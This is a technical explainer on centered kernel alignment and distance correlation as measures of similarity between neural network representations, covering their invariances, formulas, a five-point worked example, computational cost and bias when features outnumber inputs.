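# Centered kernel alignment and distance correlation as measures of similarity between neural network representations

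## Comparing a network's activations under two conditions

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which passes a list of numbers, its activations, to the next. One layer's activations over a whole set of inputs form a *representation* of those inputs. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) and distance correlation (dCor) are statistics that score how similarly two representations arrange the same inputs, normally from 0 to 1. dCor is the older of the two in its present form. Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2007) proposed it in *Measuring and Testing Dependence by Correlation of Distances* for testing whether two sets of measurements are independent. CKA grew out of work on kernels, functions that score how alike two data points are. It spread through neural network research after Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argued for it over the measures then in use in *Similarity of Neural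 Network Representations Revisited*.

Researchers mostly use the scores to check whether a representation stays similar when they change the input or the model, or whether different networks represent the same inputs similarly.

### From documents to matrices

Suppose someone runs a language model on 500 full documents and records one activation vector per document at a chosen layer. This could be the vector at the last token (a word or piece of a word) or the average over all tokens. If the layer has 4,096 features, the result is a matrix X with 500 rows and 4,096 columns. They then cut off the second half of every document and record vectors from the same layer in the same way, which gives a second matrix, Y, of the same size. They want to know how much of the arrangement in X remains in Y.

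*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the available measures, defines a representation in the standard way, as a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron.

The rows of X and Y must be paired, so that row 17 of each comes from the same document. This is because the scores measure whether documents that lie close together in X also lie close together in Y. Shuffling the rows of Y leaves the shape of its cloud of 500 points unchanged but destroys its correspondence with X. Researchers who measure alignment typically present the same stimuli to both systems, as Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) note in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, so the rows are already paired. With truncation the stimuli differ, and the pairing depends on the experimenter's decision to treat a document and its first half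 as one item.

CKA and dCor don't require the columns of the two matrices to correspond. Two networks trained from different random starting points usually won't have the same feature in column 300, and they may not even have the same number of columns. In the truncation experiment the columns do correspond, because the same weights produced both matrices, but CKA and dCor don't use this correspondence. This matters for the later discussion of behaviour.

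### Which differences should not count

A score is *invariant* to a kind of transformation if applying any transformation of that kind to either matrix doesn't change the score. Choosing a score's invariances therefore means deciding which differences between representations to ignore. Four kinds of transformation matter most for CKA and dCor.

| Transformation | What happens to X | Distances between documents | Linear CKA and dCor |
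|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | the same vector is added to every row | stay the same | stay the same |
| Rotation or reflection | X becomes XQ, where QᵀQ = I | stay the same | stay the same |
| Uniform scaling | X becomes aX, with a > 0 | all grow or shrink by the factor a | stay the same |
| Any invertible linear map | X becomes XA, with A invertible | can change unevenly | can change |

The case for ignoring translation is easy. A component that all 500 vectors share does nothing to tell one document from another. Uniform scaling is much the same: if every activation doubles, the cloud of points gets bigger and keeps its shape. (Klabunde and colleagues list dCor as sensitive to uniform scaling. That is a slip, since the scale factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula they give, and cancels.)

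Invariance to rotation needs a little more justification. Reordering the neurons is a special case of rotation, and a similarity score shouldn't depend on their order because it is arbitrary. Kornblith and colleagues add a reason from training. When the initial weights come from a rotationally symmetric distribution, such as the usual Gaussian, rotating the activations by a fixed amount leaves the distribution of training trajectories unchanged, so training is no more likely to produce one orientation than another. Klabunde and colleagues mention exceptions such as word embeddings whose axes have a meaning, like a scale from "dark" to "bright", which a rotation would destroy.

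Székely and colleagues proved that if the distance correlation (dCor) of two samples equals 1, then one is a copy of the other that has been shifted, rotated or reflected, and uniformly scaled. Conversely, any such copy has a dCor of 1 with the original.

In the fourth case, it is contested whether an invertible linear map changes the representation. Such a map can stretch some directions and shrink others, but it can't shrink any to zero. For example, three documents with two features each might be at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The first document is closest to the second. Multiplying the first feature by 10 moves the second document to (10, 0), so the first document is now closest to the third.

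On one view, two sets of activations do not differ in any way that matters if an invertible linear map relates them. A fully connected layer multiplies its input X by a weight matrix W. If X becomes XA and W becomes A⁻¹W, the product stays the same, so the network computes the same thing. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) built a measure on this view. A similar result holds for linear probes, the simple classifiers that researchers train on activations to test what can be read from them. *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that if an invertible linear map relates two models' features, a linear probe reaches the same minimum loss on either, whatever the downstream data.

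Kornblith and colleagues disagreed, partly because stretching affects training. Gradient descent on a linear model learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so the relative size of directions affects what a network learns. They also found that networks trained from different random starts develop similar large principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most). A score unaffected by stretching gives the same value to two networks that agree only in these large directions and to two that agree only in the smallest ones. A compromise is also hard to find. A score unaffected by both rotation and separate rescaling of each feature is unaffected by every invertible linear map, because any such map is a rotation, then a rescaling along the axes, then another rotation.

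### Why linear invariance fails with few inputs

The older measures mostly came from canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds a weighted sum of the columns of X and a weighted sum of the columns of Y that correlate as strongly as possible across the documents. It then finds a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A common summary score is the average of the resulting correlations. A different choice of weights can undo any invertible linear map of X, so CCA is invariant to all such maps.

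Kornblith and colleagues proved that a similarity score unchanged by invertible linear transformations of the features cannot be informative when there are at least as many features as inputs. Let X and Y be n × p matrices whose n rows are linearly independent, which requires p ≥ n. If a score s satisfies s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) for every invertible A and every Z, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z.

The proof extends X and Y to invertible square matrices. X has n independent rows in a space of p dimensions, so adding p − n rows that form a basis for the remaining directions gives an invertible matrix X′. Extending Y in the same way gives Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is also invertible, and X′A = Y′. The first n rows of this equation are XA = Y, so an invertible linear map takes X to Y, and a score that is invariant to such maps does not change when X is replaced by Y.

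With 500 documents and 4,096 features the consequence is drastic. Put X itself in the place of Z, and the theorem gives s(Y, X) = s(X, X): the truncated documents match the whole ones as well as the whole ones match themselves. So would Y with its rows shuffled, and so would 500 rows of random noise. (Centring the columns, which CCA normally requires, lowers the highest possible rank to n − 1. The same argument then goes through with n − 1 in place of n.)

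More data would help in principle, but this layer would require well over 4,096 documents. Kornblith and colleagues observe that some convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, have layers with more neurons than there are examples in the training set, and it would be odd if comparing two networks took more data than training them. Another option is to shrink the matrices first. Raghu and colleagues keep only the principal components that account for most of the variance, usually 99%, and run CCA on those. This can bring the number of columns below the number of inputs, but it loses the invariance that motivated CCA, because a linear map can now change which components are kept.

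The alternative to matching features is to compare documents with one another inside each representation. X and Y each get a 500 × 500 table whose entry (i, j) measures how similar documents i and j are, by inner product or by distance, and the two tables are then compared entry by entry. The size of a table doesn't depend on the number of features, so the two layers can have different widths. Rotating X doesn't change its table, but stretching X does. The theorem is no longer an obstacle, because 500 independent vectors can produce many different tables and nothing forces two of them to agree.

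Kornblith and colleagues took the idea of comparing sets of pairwise similarities from neuroscience, where it is called representational similarity analysis. Psychologists were making such comparisons as early as 1970. CKA and dCor both take this approach. Linear CKA compares tables of inner products, and dCor compares tables of Euclidean distances.

Similarity measures that lack linear invariance can give an imperfect score to two networks that compute the same function. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, Armenta (2026) rescaled individual neurons in trained image classifiers and compensated in the next layer's weights, so that each network computed exactly the same function as before. None of the eight standard similarity measures that returned a value gave a perfect score. Plain CCA would have, because it is invariant to invertible linear transformations, which is also why it gives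 a perfect score to noise when inputs are few.

### Three claims a high score might support

A score of 0.95 between X and Y would be much stronger evidence for some of the conclusions a researcher might draw than for others: that truncation preserved the geometry of the representation, that the same information is still present, or that the network behaves the same way.

CKA and dCor measure geometry. A high value means that the pattern of similarities among these 500 documents, at this layer, is much the same in both conditions. Whether a value counts as high depends on the value expected for unrelated data.

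A low score does not show that information has been lost, because an invertible linear map can greatly change the geometry while preserving everything a linear probe could read. A high linear CKA score does indicate that linear readouts of X and Y tend to make similar predictions. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) makes this connection precise. If each document is given a random target number, one linear readout can be fitted to the targets from X and another from Y, each with a penalty on large weights. The agreement between the two sets of predictions, averaged over many random targets and normalised, is exactly linear CKA.

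A high score is therefore evidence about what linear readouts can extract from the activations, but only on average over random targets. Researchers usually care about a specific target, such as whether a document is a complaint. If that distinction lies along a direction with little variance, truncation could erase it while barely changing the score.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) gives a strict definition of when two representations carry the same information about the input: neither adds anything about the input once the other is known. They are equivalent for a particular task if neither adds anything about the answer once the other is known. Carrying the same information guarantees equivalence for every task whose answer is a function of the input, but equivalence for a particular task doesn't guarantee that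 the representations carry the same information. The guarantee requires exactly equal information, so a CKA of 0.95 isn't enough. For truncated documents, this requirement usually can't be met, because activations on the truncated text can reflect the deleted half only as far as the remaining half predicts it. It is more sensible to ask whether information about a specific property survives, which a probe for that property tests more directly than a similarity score does.

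The similarity between two sets of activations is not a reliable guide to whether the network's behaviour changed. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied linear networks with two layers of weights, for which they could describe every optimal solution exactly. They proved that networks computing the same function can have very different tables of pairwise comparisons between inputs, and that the same hidden representation can serve different functions because the next layer can change. They also adjusted a nonlinear network trained to recognise handwritten digits until its hidden activations for 1,024 images, plotted together, formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted labels on the training set.

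In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) extended the result to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. One of their methods is to add hidden neurons to which the output layer gives zero weight. These neurons affect the pairwise table but not the output, so two networks that compute exactly the same function can have nearly uncorrelated tables.

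These proofs show what is possible, but ordinary training may rarely produce such cases. Braun and colleagues found that solutions robust to noise in the weights must have one particular table, fixed by the training data. Robustness to noise in the inputs does not have this effect, and neither does good performance on new data. Braun and colleagues suggest that pressure toward robustness to weight noise may be why separately trained networks often look alike.

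The constructions also all alter the weights, whereas truncating a document does not. In one respect, this makes it less safe to infer behaviour from CKA or dCor for the 500 documents. The usual reason for ignoring a rotation is that the next layer could compensate for it, but here the next layer is fixed. If truncation rotated all 500 vectors in the same way, or shifted them all by the same amount, CKA and dCor would both equal 1, but the later layers would receive quite different inputs and might well produce different outputs. Later layers also use activations at other tokens, which a single vector per document may leave out.

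Inferring differences in representations from behaviour is sounder than the reverse, but only when the outputs differ. Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two models' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. Matching outputs are much weaker evidence that the representations match, since the inputs may have been easy. Anyone claiming that the model treats truncated documents as it treats whole ones has to compare its outputs as well as its representations.

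## How CKA and distance correlation are calculated

CKA and dCor both start with a table of pairwise comparisons between inputs for each representation, remove the row and column averages from both tables, and measure how well the tables agree. Linear CKA compares inputs using inner products, while dCor uses Euclidean distances. This difference affects how much far-apart inputs count and whether the score can detect a curved relationship.

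### Linear CKA

The inner product of two activation vectors is the sum of the products of their matching features. It is large when the vectors are long and point the same way, and negative when they point in opposite directions. The inner products between all pairs of rows of X form the *Gram matrix* K = XXᵀ, and those of Y form L = YYᵀ.

Inner products depend on where the origin is. Adding the same vector c to every row of X changes entry (i, j) by xᵢ·c + xⱼ·c + c·c, although the documents haven't moved relative to one another. *Double centring* fixes this. It subtracts from each entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, and adds back the mean of the whole table:

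K̃ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − (mean of row i) − (mean of column j) + (mean of all entries)

Double centring removes any part of a table that depends only on the row or only on the column, as well as any constant. For example, a part that depends only on the row equals its row mean, and its column mean equals its overall mean, so everything cancels. The terms that c introduced are all of these kinds, so they disappear. Several results below use the same cancellation.

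In matrix notation, K̃ = HKH, where H is the identity matrix minus a matrix whose entries are all 1/n. When the entries of K are inner products, subtracting the mean from each column of X before computing them gives the same K̃.

The *Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues proposed in 2005 as a test statistic for independence, multiplies the two centred tables entry by entry and adds up the products:

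HSIC(K, L) = Σᵢⱼ K̃ᵢⱼ L̃ᵢⱼ / (n − 1)²

Some papers divide by n² instead, which makes no difference to CKA. The sum is large when pairs of documents that are unusually similar in X are also unusually similar in Y. Kornblith and colleagues point out that if similarity is measured by inner products and the columns of X and Y are centred, the sum equals ‖YᵀX‖², the total of the squared entries of YᵀX. Each entry is n − 1 times the covariance between one feature of Y and one feature of X, so linear HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances over all such pairs of features, and it can't be negative.

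HSIC grows when the activations grow, so CKA divides it by the value each table has with itself:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

This is a cosine. If each centred table is written out as one long list of n² numbers, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. For inner products, again with centred columns, it becomes

linear CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Linear CKA is 0 when no feature of X correlates with any feature of Y, and 1 when one centred table is a positive multiple of the other. If X and Y have one feature each, it is the square of the ordinary (Pearson) correlation.

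The formula for linear CKA is much older than its use on neural networks. Statisticians have known it as the RV coefficient since 1976, and Kornblith and colleagues also identify it with Tucker's congruence coefficient, which dates from 1951.

### How high-variance directions dominate linear CKA

Linear CKA can also be written in terms of principal components. Let u₁, u₂ and so on be the eigenvectors of the centred Gram matrix of X. Each is a list of n numbers, one per document, giving the documents' positions along one principal component, scaled to length 1. The matching eigenvalue λᵢ is proportional to the variance along that component. With vⱼ and μⱼ for the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of Y,

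linear CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² × Σⱼ μⱼ²)

The term (uᵢ·vⱼ)² is the squared correlation between component i of X and component j of Y. A summary score for CCA, the linearly invariant method, adds these squared correlations with equal weights and divides by the number of columns in the narrower matrix. CKA weights each squared correlation by the product of the two components' eigenvalues.

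The weights make a large difference. Suppose representations X and Y of the 500 documents each have ten components, one with eigenvalue 10 and nine with eigenvalue 1. The largest component is the same in both, and the other nine in X are uncorrelated with the other nine in Y. Linear CKA is then 10 × 10 / (100 + 9), or about 0.92, while the equally weighted CCA score is 0.1 because only one of the ten components matches. The shared component holds only 53% of the variance in each representation, so linear CKA can be 0.92 even when nearly half the variance in each is uncorrelated with the other.

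Kornblith and colleagues regard this weighting as an advantage because they expect small components to matter less. Their separately trained networks also shared only a few large components. In image classifiers trained on ten classes, the second-to-last layer had 64 units, but the shared part had about ten dimensions, matching the number of classes.

Other weightings are possible. Kornblith and colleagues show that a regularised form of CCA, suitably normalised, moves between CCA, linear regression and linear CKA as its penalty changes. No theorem establishes that the product of the eigenvalues is the right weight for comparing networks.

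### Representational similarity analysis and the effect of centring

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), the older method from neuroscience, usually compares tables of distances and skips the double centring. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, showed that of these two differences from CKA, only the centring matters if RSA uses squared Euclidean distances and compares its tables by their cosine.

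The argument takes two lines. The squared distance between documents i and j is

‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ

The first term depends only on the row and the second only on the column, so double centring removes both and leaves −2K̃. The same holds for Y, and the two factors of −2 cancel in the cosine. Linear CKA is therefore the cosine between two double-centred tables of squared distances.

Without centring, RSA scores can be too high, because distances are never negative and any two tables of them have something in common. Williams gives a minimal example with three inputs in two dimensions, where the uncentred score is at least 1/3 wherever the points lie. In one arrangement that gives this minimum, inputs 2 and 3 are at the same point in X, and input 1 is one unit away. In Y, input 1 is halfway between the other two, one unit from each. The squared distances for the pairs (1, 2), (1,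 3) and (2, 3) are 1, 1 and 0 in X, and 1, 1 and 4 in Y. The uncentred score is the cosine between these two sets of distances, 2 / (√2 × √18) = 1/3, while linear CKA is 0.

Williams leaves open whether RSA should always use centring. The equivalence with CKA also doesn't cover every version of RSA. Many researchers compare their distance tables by rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances, and the resulting scores can differ from CKA on the same data.

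### The radial basis function kernel

CKA works with any valid kernel, meaning any similarity function that acts as an inner product after some transformation of the data. Apart from the inner product itself, the usual choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / (2σ²))

The RBF kernel equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The centring, HSIC and normalisation steps stay the same, except that the RBF table itself needs double centring. Centring the columns of X no longer works as a shortcut, because it doesn't change the distances between vectors and so doesn't change the table.

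The bandwidth σ sets the distance beyond which two documents no longer count as similar. Kornblith and colleagues set it to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, so σ doubles if all activations double. This preserves invariance to uniform scaling, which a fixed σ would not.

If the bandwidth σ is far smaller than every distance between documents, each document is similar only to itself. Both tables are then close to the identity matrix, and CKA is close to 1 even for unrelated data. If σ is far larger than every distance, the exponential is nearly linear, and k(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≈ 1 − ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / (2σ²). Double centring removes the 1 and leaves a multiple of the squared distance, so the score approaches linear CKA.

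Between the extremes, the kernel compresses large distances. Williams expresses this by converting the RBF kernel into a squared distance, 2 − 2k(xᵢ, xⱼ), which rises with the original distance but never exceeds 2. Two documents that are already far apart relative to σ can therefore move much further apart with almost no effect on the score.

Kornblith and colleagues found that the linear and RBF kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, and they used the linear kernel by default. The RBF bandwidth, σ, mattered in a test of matching each layer of one network to the same layer of another. RBF CKA matched layers correctly 99.3% of the time when σ was 0.8 times the median distance and 80.6% of the time when it was 0.2 times that distance. An RBF CKA score is therefore incompletely defined without its bandwidth.

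The RBF kernel has the theoretical advantage of being universal, so an HSIC of zero in the whole population implies that the two sets of variables are independent. The inner product isn't universal, and linear HSIC can be zero even for variables that depend on each other completely.

### Distance correlation

dCor starts from plain Euclidean distances, without squaring them. Székely and colleagues define the sample version in four steps:

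1. Compute the distance between every pair of rows in each matrix: aᵢⱼ = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ and bᵢⱼ = ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖.
2. Double-centre both tables to get A and B.
3. Average the products of matching entries to get the squared distance covariance: dCov²(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ Bᵢⱼ / n².
4. Normalise, and take the square root:

dCor²(X, Y) = dCov²(X, Y) / √(dCov²(X, X) × dCov²(Y, Y))

If all the rows of one matrix are identical, the denominator is zero, and dCor is 0 by definition.

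These formulas estimate a property of the population from which the inputs come. Székely and colleagues define that property through characteristic functions. The characteristic function of a random vector X is f_X(t), the average of exp(i t·X), where i here is the imaginary unit. It determines the distribution of X completely. Two random vectors are independent exactly when their joint characteristic function f_XY(t, s) equals the product f_X(t) f_Y(s) for every t and s. The squared distance covariance measures the total departure from that equality:

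dCov²(X, Y) = ∫ |f_XY(t, s) − f_X(t) f_Y(s)|² w(t, s) dt ds

The weight w(t, s) is 1 / (c ‖t‖^(p+1) ‖s‖^(q+1)), where p and q are the numbers of features and c is a constant that depends on p and q.

The main theorem about dCor is that if X and Y have finite means, their population dCor is 0 if and only if they are independent. This follows from the definition because the quantity inside the integral is never negative and the weight is always positive, so the integral can be 0 only if the joint characteristic function equals the product of the marginal characteristic functions everywhere.

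Other weights are possible, but many fail. Székely and colleagues show that if X and Y are single variables with finite variance, a weight with a finite integral would make the normalised score approach their squared Pearson correlation as both variables are scaled towards zero. A change of units could then bring the score of a dependent but uncorrelated pair arbitrarily close to zero. The weight they chose has an infinite integral, which avoids this problem and makes the score independent of scale.

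The same population quantity has a form without characteristic functions, which Székely and Rizzo (2014) give in *Partial Distance Correlation with Methods for Dissimilarities*, a paper that also introduces a debiased estimator and a version of dCor that controls for a third variable. Let (X, Y), (X′, Y′) and (X″, Y″) be three independent draws from the population, and let E stand for the average. Write a for the distance between X and X′, b for the distance between Y and Y′, and b″ for the distance between Y and Y″. Then

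dCov²(X, Y) = E[ab] + E[a] × E[b] − 2E[ab″]

The first term pairs distances from the same two draws. The other terms subtract the value the first term would have if the variables were independent, as double centring does in a sample.

dCor attracted statisticians because it detects relationships that ordinary correlation misses. *Introducing the discussion paper by Székely and Rizzo* (2010), an editorial in a statistics journal, illustrates this with simulated shapes whose horizontal and vertical coordinates depend on each other but have a Pearson correlation of essentially zero. dCor reveals the dependence.

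The theorem is less useful for comparing networks than for testing independence. X and Y both come from the same documents, or from documents and their shortened versions, so they are almost never independent, and the population dCor is almost always above zero. When one representation determines the other, the theorem guarantees only that the score is above zero, not that it is high.

### Papers that report dCor and papers that report its square

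Some papers skip the final square root and still call the result distance correlation. Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, define a score called DistCorr that equals dCor squared. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) uses the same squared quantity but calls it dCor. *CoMFLP* (2023), which compares the layers of speech recognition networks to decide which ones to remove, takes the root. Klabunde and colleagues omit the root but label the result as squared distance correlation.

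The name "distance correlation" is used for both dCor and its square, and both range from 0 to 1, so the formula in the methods section is the only reliable way to tell which one a paper reports. The difference between the two can be larger than the effects that researchers study. For example, a dCor of 0.7 is a squared dCor of 0.49, so identical results from two papers could look 0.21 apart.

The formula for dCor takes a square root and the formula for CKA does not, so CKA should be compared with dCor squared. For example, if two single features have a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, their linear CKA in the population is 0.25. The formula that Székely and colleagues derive for this case gives a dCor squared of about 0.21 and a dCor of about 0.45. For jointly normal variables, dCor is always between 0.89 and 1 times the absolute correlation.

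A sample dCor of exactly 1 requires two clouds of points with the same shape. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* also describes a looser condition, in which a dCor near 1 means that one embedding is becoming a monotonic function of the other. But a monotonic change can lower dCor. Cubing a set of numbers, for example, stretches some gaps more than others and normally brings dCor below 1.

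### Both scores as cosines between distance tables

Linear CKA and dCor squared turn out to be the same calculation with different exponents. Linear CKA is the cosine between two double-centred tables of squared distances, by the argument in the discussion of RSA. For dCor squared, the factors of 1/n² in step 4 cancel, which leaves

dCor² = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ Bᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Bᵢⱼ²)

Squared distance correlation (dCor²) is the cosine between two double-centred tables of unsquared distances, one for each representation. If every distance is first raised to a power q, the cosine equals linear CKA when q = 2 and dCor² when q = 1.

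The two measures came from separate fields, and the connection took some time to establish. The obstacle was the infinite integral of the weight in the definition of dCov, which rules out any continuous kernel that depends only on the difference between two points, as the RBF kernel does. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, solved the problem with a kernel that also depends on where the points are:

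k(x, x′) = ½ (‖x‖^q + ‖x′‖^q − ‖x − x′‖^q)

They showed that this is a valid kernel for any q above 0 and up to 2. At q = 2 it reduces to the inner product x·x′, and at q = 1 it is the kernel behind dCor. Each of the first two terms depends only on the row or only on the column, so double centring removes them and leaves −½ times the centred distance table. The squared distance covariance is therefore exactly four times the corresponding HSIC, provided both are divided by n². The 4 cancels on normalisation, so dCor squared is CKA with the q = 1 kernel.

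The exponent decides how much far-apart inputs count:

| Entry for a pair of inputs | Cosine after double centring | Effect on the entry if a large distance doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance, or inner product | Linear CKA | 4 times as large |
| Distance | dCor squared | 2 times as large |
| RBF kernel | RBF CKA | Almost none, once the distance is well above σ |

If one document lies a large distance R from all the others, the largest entry in its row after centring grows in proportion to R² for linear CKA and R for dCor. The cosine depends on products and squares of entries, so the document's contribution to the sums grows roughly as R⁴ for linear CKA and R² for dCor. Doubling R multiplies that contribution by about 16 and 4, respectively. Both scores give most weight to the widest separations in the data, but the effect is much stronger for linear CKA, which makes outliers a particular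 concern there.

Stretching one direction also lowers dCor squared less than linear CKA, because dCor squared doesn't square the stretched distances. For example, if we multiply the first feature of the three documents at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2) by 10, linear CKA between the original and stretched versions is 0.49, while dCor squared is 0.67 and dCor is 0.82.

The theorem that a score of zero implies independence holds only when the exponent on the distances is below 2. Székely and colleagues note that when the exponent is exactly 2 and both variables are one-dimensional, the square root of the score is the absolute Pearson correlation, which can be zero for dependent variables.

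Smaller exponents are also better at picking up fine detail. Sejdinovic and colleagues generated pairs of numbers whose dependence followed a sine wave, and raised the frequency to make the dependence harder to detect. The test with q = 1 was more powerful than one with an RBF kernel whose bandwidth was the median distance, and smaller exponents did better still. On a second benchmark, with 128 samples in two dimensions, the RBF kernel was more powerful than q = 1 but less powerful than exponents of 1/3 and below. They concluded that q = 1 is a reasonable default, though not the most powerful choice on either benchmark. These experiments tested only whether dependence was present, so they don't settle which exponent best measures how similar two representations are when they are already known to be dependent.

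### An example with five points

Let X have a single feature with the values x = (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2), and let Y contain their squares, y = (4, 1, 0, 1, 4). x determines y, but their Pearson correlation is zero.

For linear CKA, centring changes y to (2, −1, −2, −1, 2) and leaves x unchanged. The entries of the double-centred Gram matrices are the products of these centred values. Each cell in the table below shows the entry for x multiplied by the entry for y.

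| x | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **−2** | 4 × 4 | 2 × −2 | 0 × −4 | −2 × −2 | −4 × 4 | 0 |
| **−1** | 2 × −2 | 1 × 1 | 0 × 2 | −1 × 1 | −2 × −2 | 0 |
| **0** | 0 × −4 | 0 × 2 | 0 × 4 | 0 × 2 | 0 × −4 | 0 |
| **1** | −2 × −2 | −1 × 1 | 0 × 2 | 1 × 1 | 2 × −2 | 0 |
| **2** | −4 × 4 | −2 × −2 | 0 × −4 | 2 × −2 | 4 × 4 | 0 |

Every row cancels, so linear CKA is 0.

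For dCor, the distances between the x values run from 0 to 4. The row means are 2, 1.4, 1.2, 1.4 and 2, and the overall mean is 1.6. The entry for the pair (−2, 2), for instance, is 4 − 2 − 2 + 1.6 = 1.6. The y distances have row means of 2, 1.4, 2, 1.4 and 2 and an overall mean of 1.76. The double-centred distance tables, again with x first and y second, are:

| x | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Row total |
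|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **−2** | −2.4 × −2.24 | −0.8 × 1.36 | 0.4 × 1.76 | 1.2 × 1.36 | 1.6 × −2.24 | 3.04 |
| **−1** | −0.8 × 1.36 | −1.2 × −1.04 | 0 × −0.64 | 0.8 × −1.04 | 1.2 × 1.36 | 0.96 |
| **0** | 0.4 × 1.76 | 0 × −0.64 | −0.8 × −2.24 | 0 × −0.64 | 0.4 × 1.76 | 3.20 |
| **1** | 1.2 × 1.36 | 0.8 × −1.04 | 0 × −0.64 | −1.2 × −1.04 | −0.8 × 1.36 | 0.96 |
| **2** | 1.6 × −2.24 | 1.2 × 1.36 | 0.4 × 1.76 | −0.8 × 1.36 | −2.4 × −2.24 | 3.04 |

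The products add up to 11.2. The squared entries add up to 30.4 for x and 58.24 for y. dCor squared is therefore 11.2 / √(30.4 × 58.24), or about 0.27, and dCor is about 0.52.

The corners of the tables show why the scores differ. The points x = −2 and x = 2 have the same y, so the first and last y entries in the top row are equal. The matching x entries cancel in the Gram matrix, where they are 4 and −4, but not in the distance table, where they are −2.4 and 1.6. Squaring also gives the corners more weight in linear CKA, where they make up 64% of the sum of squares in the x table, compared with 55% for dCor.

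RBF CKA detects the curve too, but the score depends heavily on the bandwidth. It is about 0.22 if σ is the median distance in each representation, and about 0.44 if σ is half that.

Five points are too few for any of these values to be reliable estimates. Over all 120 ways of pairing the five x values with the five y values, dCor squared averages about 0.42, and the actual pairing gives a lower value than that. The five pairs therefore provide no evidence of dependence if they are a sample from a larger population. If they were the whole population, each equally likely, 0.27 would be the exact value and would prove dependence.

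### Time and memory

Both scores compare every input with every other, so the time and memory they need grow with the square of the number of inputs. With n inputs and p features, filling one table takes on the order of n²p operations, and storing it takes n² numbers. Centring two tables and adding up their products takes on the order of n² more operations. HSIC is often written as the trace of the matrix product KHLH, but a program that multiplies those matrices directly needs about n³ operations to get the same number. Székely and colleagues give the time and memory needed for distance covariance as proportional to n², treating the number of features as fixed.

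A table for 500 documents has 250,000 entries and takes up 2 megabytes at 8 bytes per entry. A table for 100,000 documents takes up 80 gigabytes.

Linear CKA can avoid the input-by-input tables, because the formula with ‖YᵀX‖² needs only feature-by-feature tables. If both layers have p features, each table takes on the order of np² operations to fill and holds p² numbers. With 4,096 features, each one takes up about 134 megabytes, regardless of the number of inputs. Feature tables need less computation and memory than input tables only when there are more inputs than features.

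dCor and RBF CKA have no equivalent shortcut, since a distance between two documents doesn't split into a sum of separate products of features. A program can save memory by computing the distances in blocks, once to find the row means and again to add up the products, but it still has to compute all of them.

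## How the number of inputs and features changes the scores

Plain CKA and dCor can come close to 1 for two unrelated representations when there are many features and few inputs, as with 500 documents and a layer of 4,096 features. Simulations show the problem most clearly, because whoever generates the data knows the true similarity.

### Why unrelated data can score close to 1

Suppose X and Y each have 500 rows and 4,096 columns, and we fill both with independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The true similarity is 0, but plain linear CKA is about 0.89.

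The diagonals of the two Gram matrices cause this effect. Entry (i, i) is the inner product of a document's vector with itself, which is always positive and here is about 4,096. Entry (i, j) for two different documents is a sum of 4,096 products with random signs. Most of these products cancel, so the sum typically has a magnitude of about √4,096 = 64.

HSIC multiplies the two tables entry by entry. The off-diagonal products are negative as often as positive and roughly cancel. The 500 diagonal products are all positive, however we pair the rows, and add up to about 500 × 4,096². When CKA compares a table with itself, the total also includes the squares of the 249,500 off-diagonal entries, and these squares average 4,096. The diagonal makes up 89% of that larger total, so the score between the two tables is 0.89.

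With N inputs and P features in each matrix, the same calculation gives

plain linear CKA for unrelated data ≈ P / (P + N + 1)

For two unrelated random matrices with N inputs and P features each, linear CKA is approximately P / (P + N + 1). With 4,096 features, this falls from 0.89 for 500 inputs to 0.45 for 5,000 and 0.08 for 50,000. If the matrices have different numbers of features, P₁ and P₂, the approximation becomes √(P₁ / (P₁ + N + 1)) × √(P₂ / (P₂ + N + 1)). *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) takes this formula from earlier work on the RV coefficient, the older name for linear CKA.

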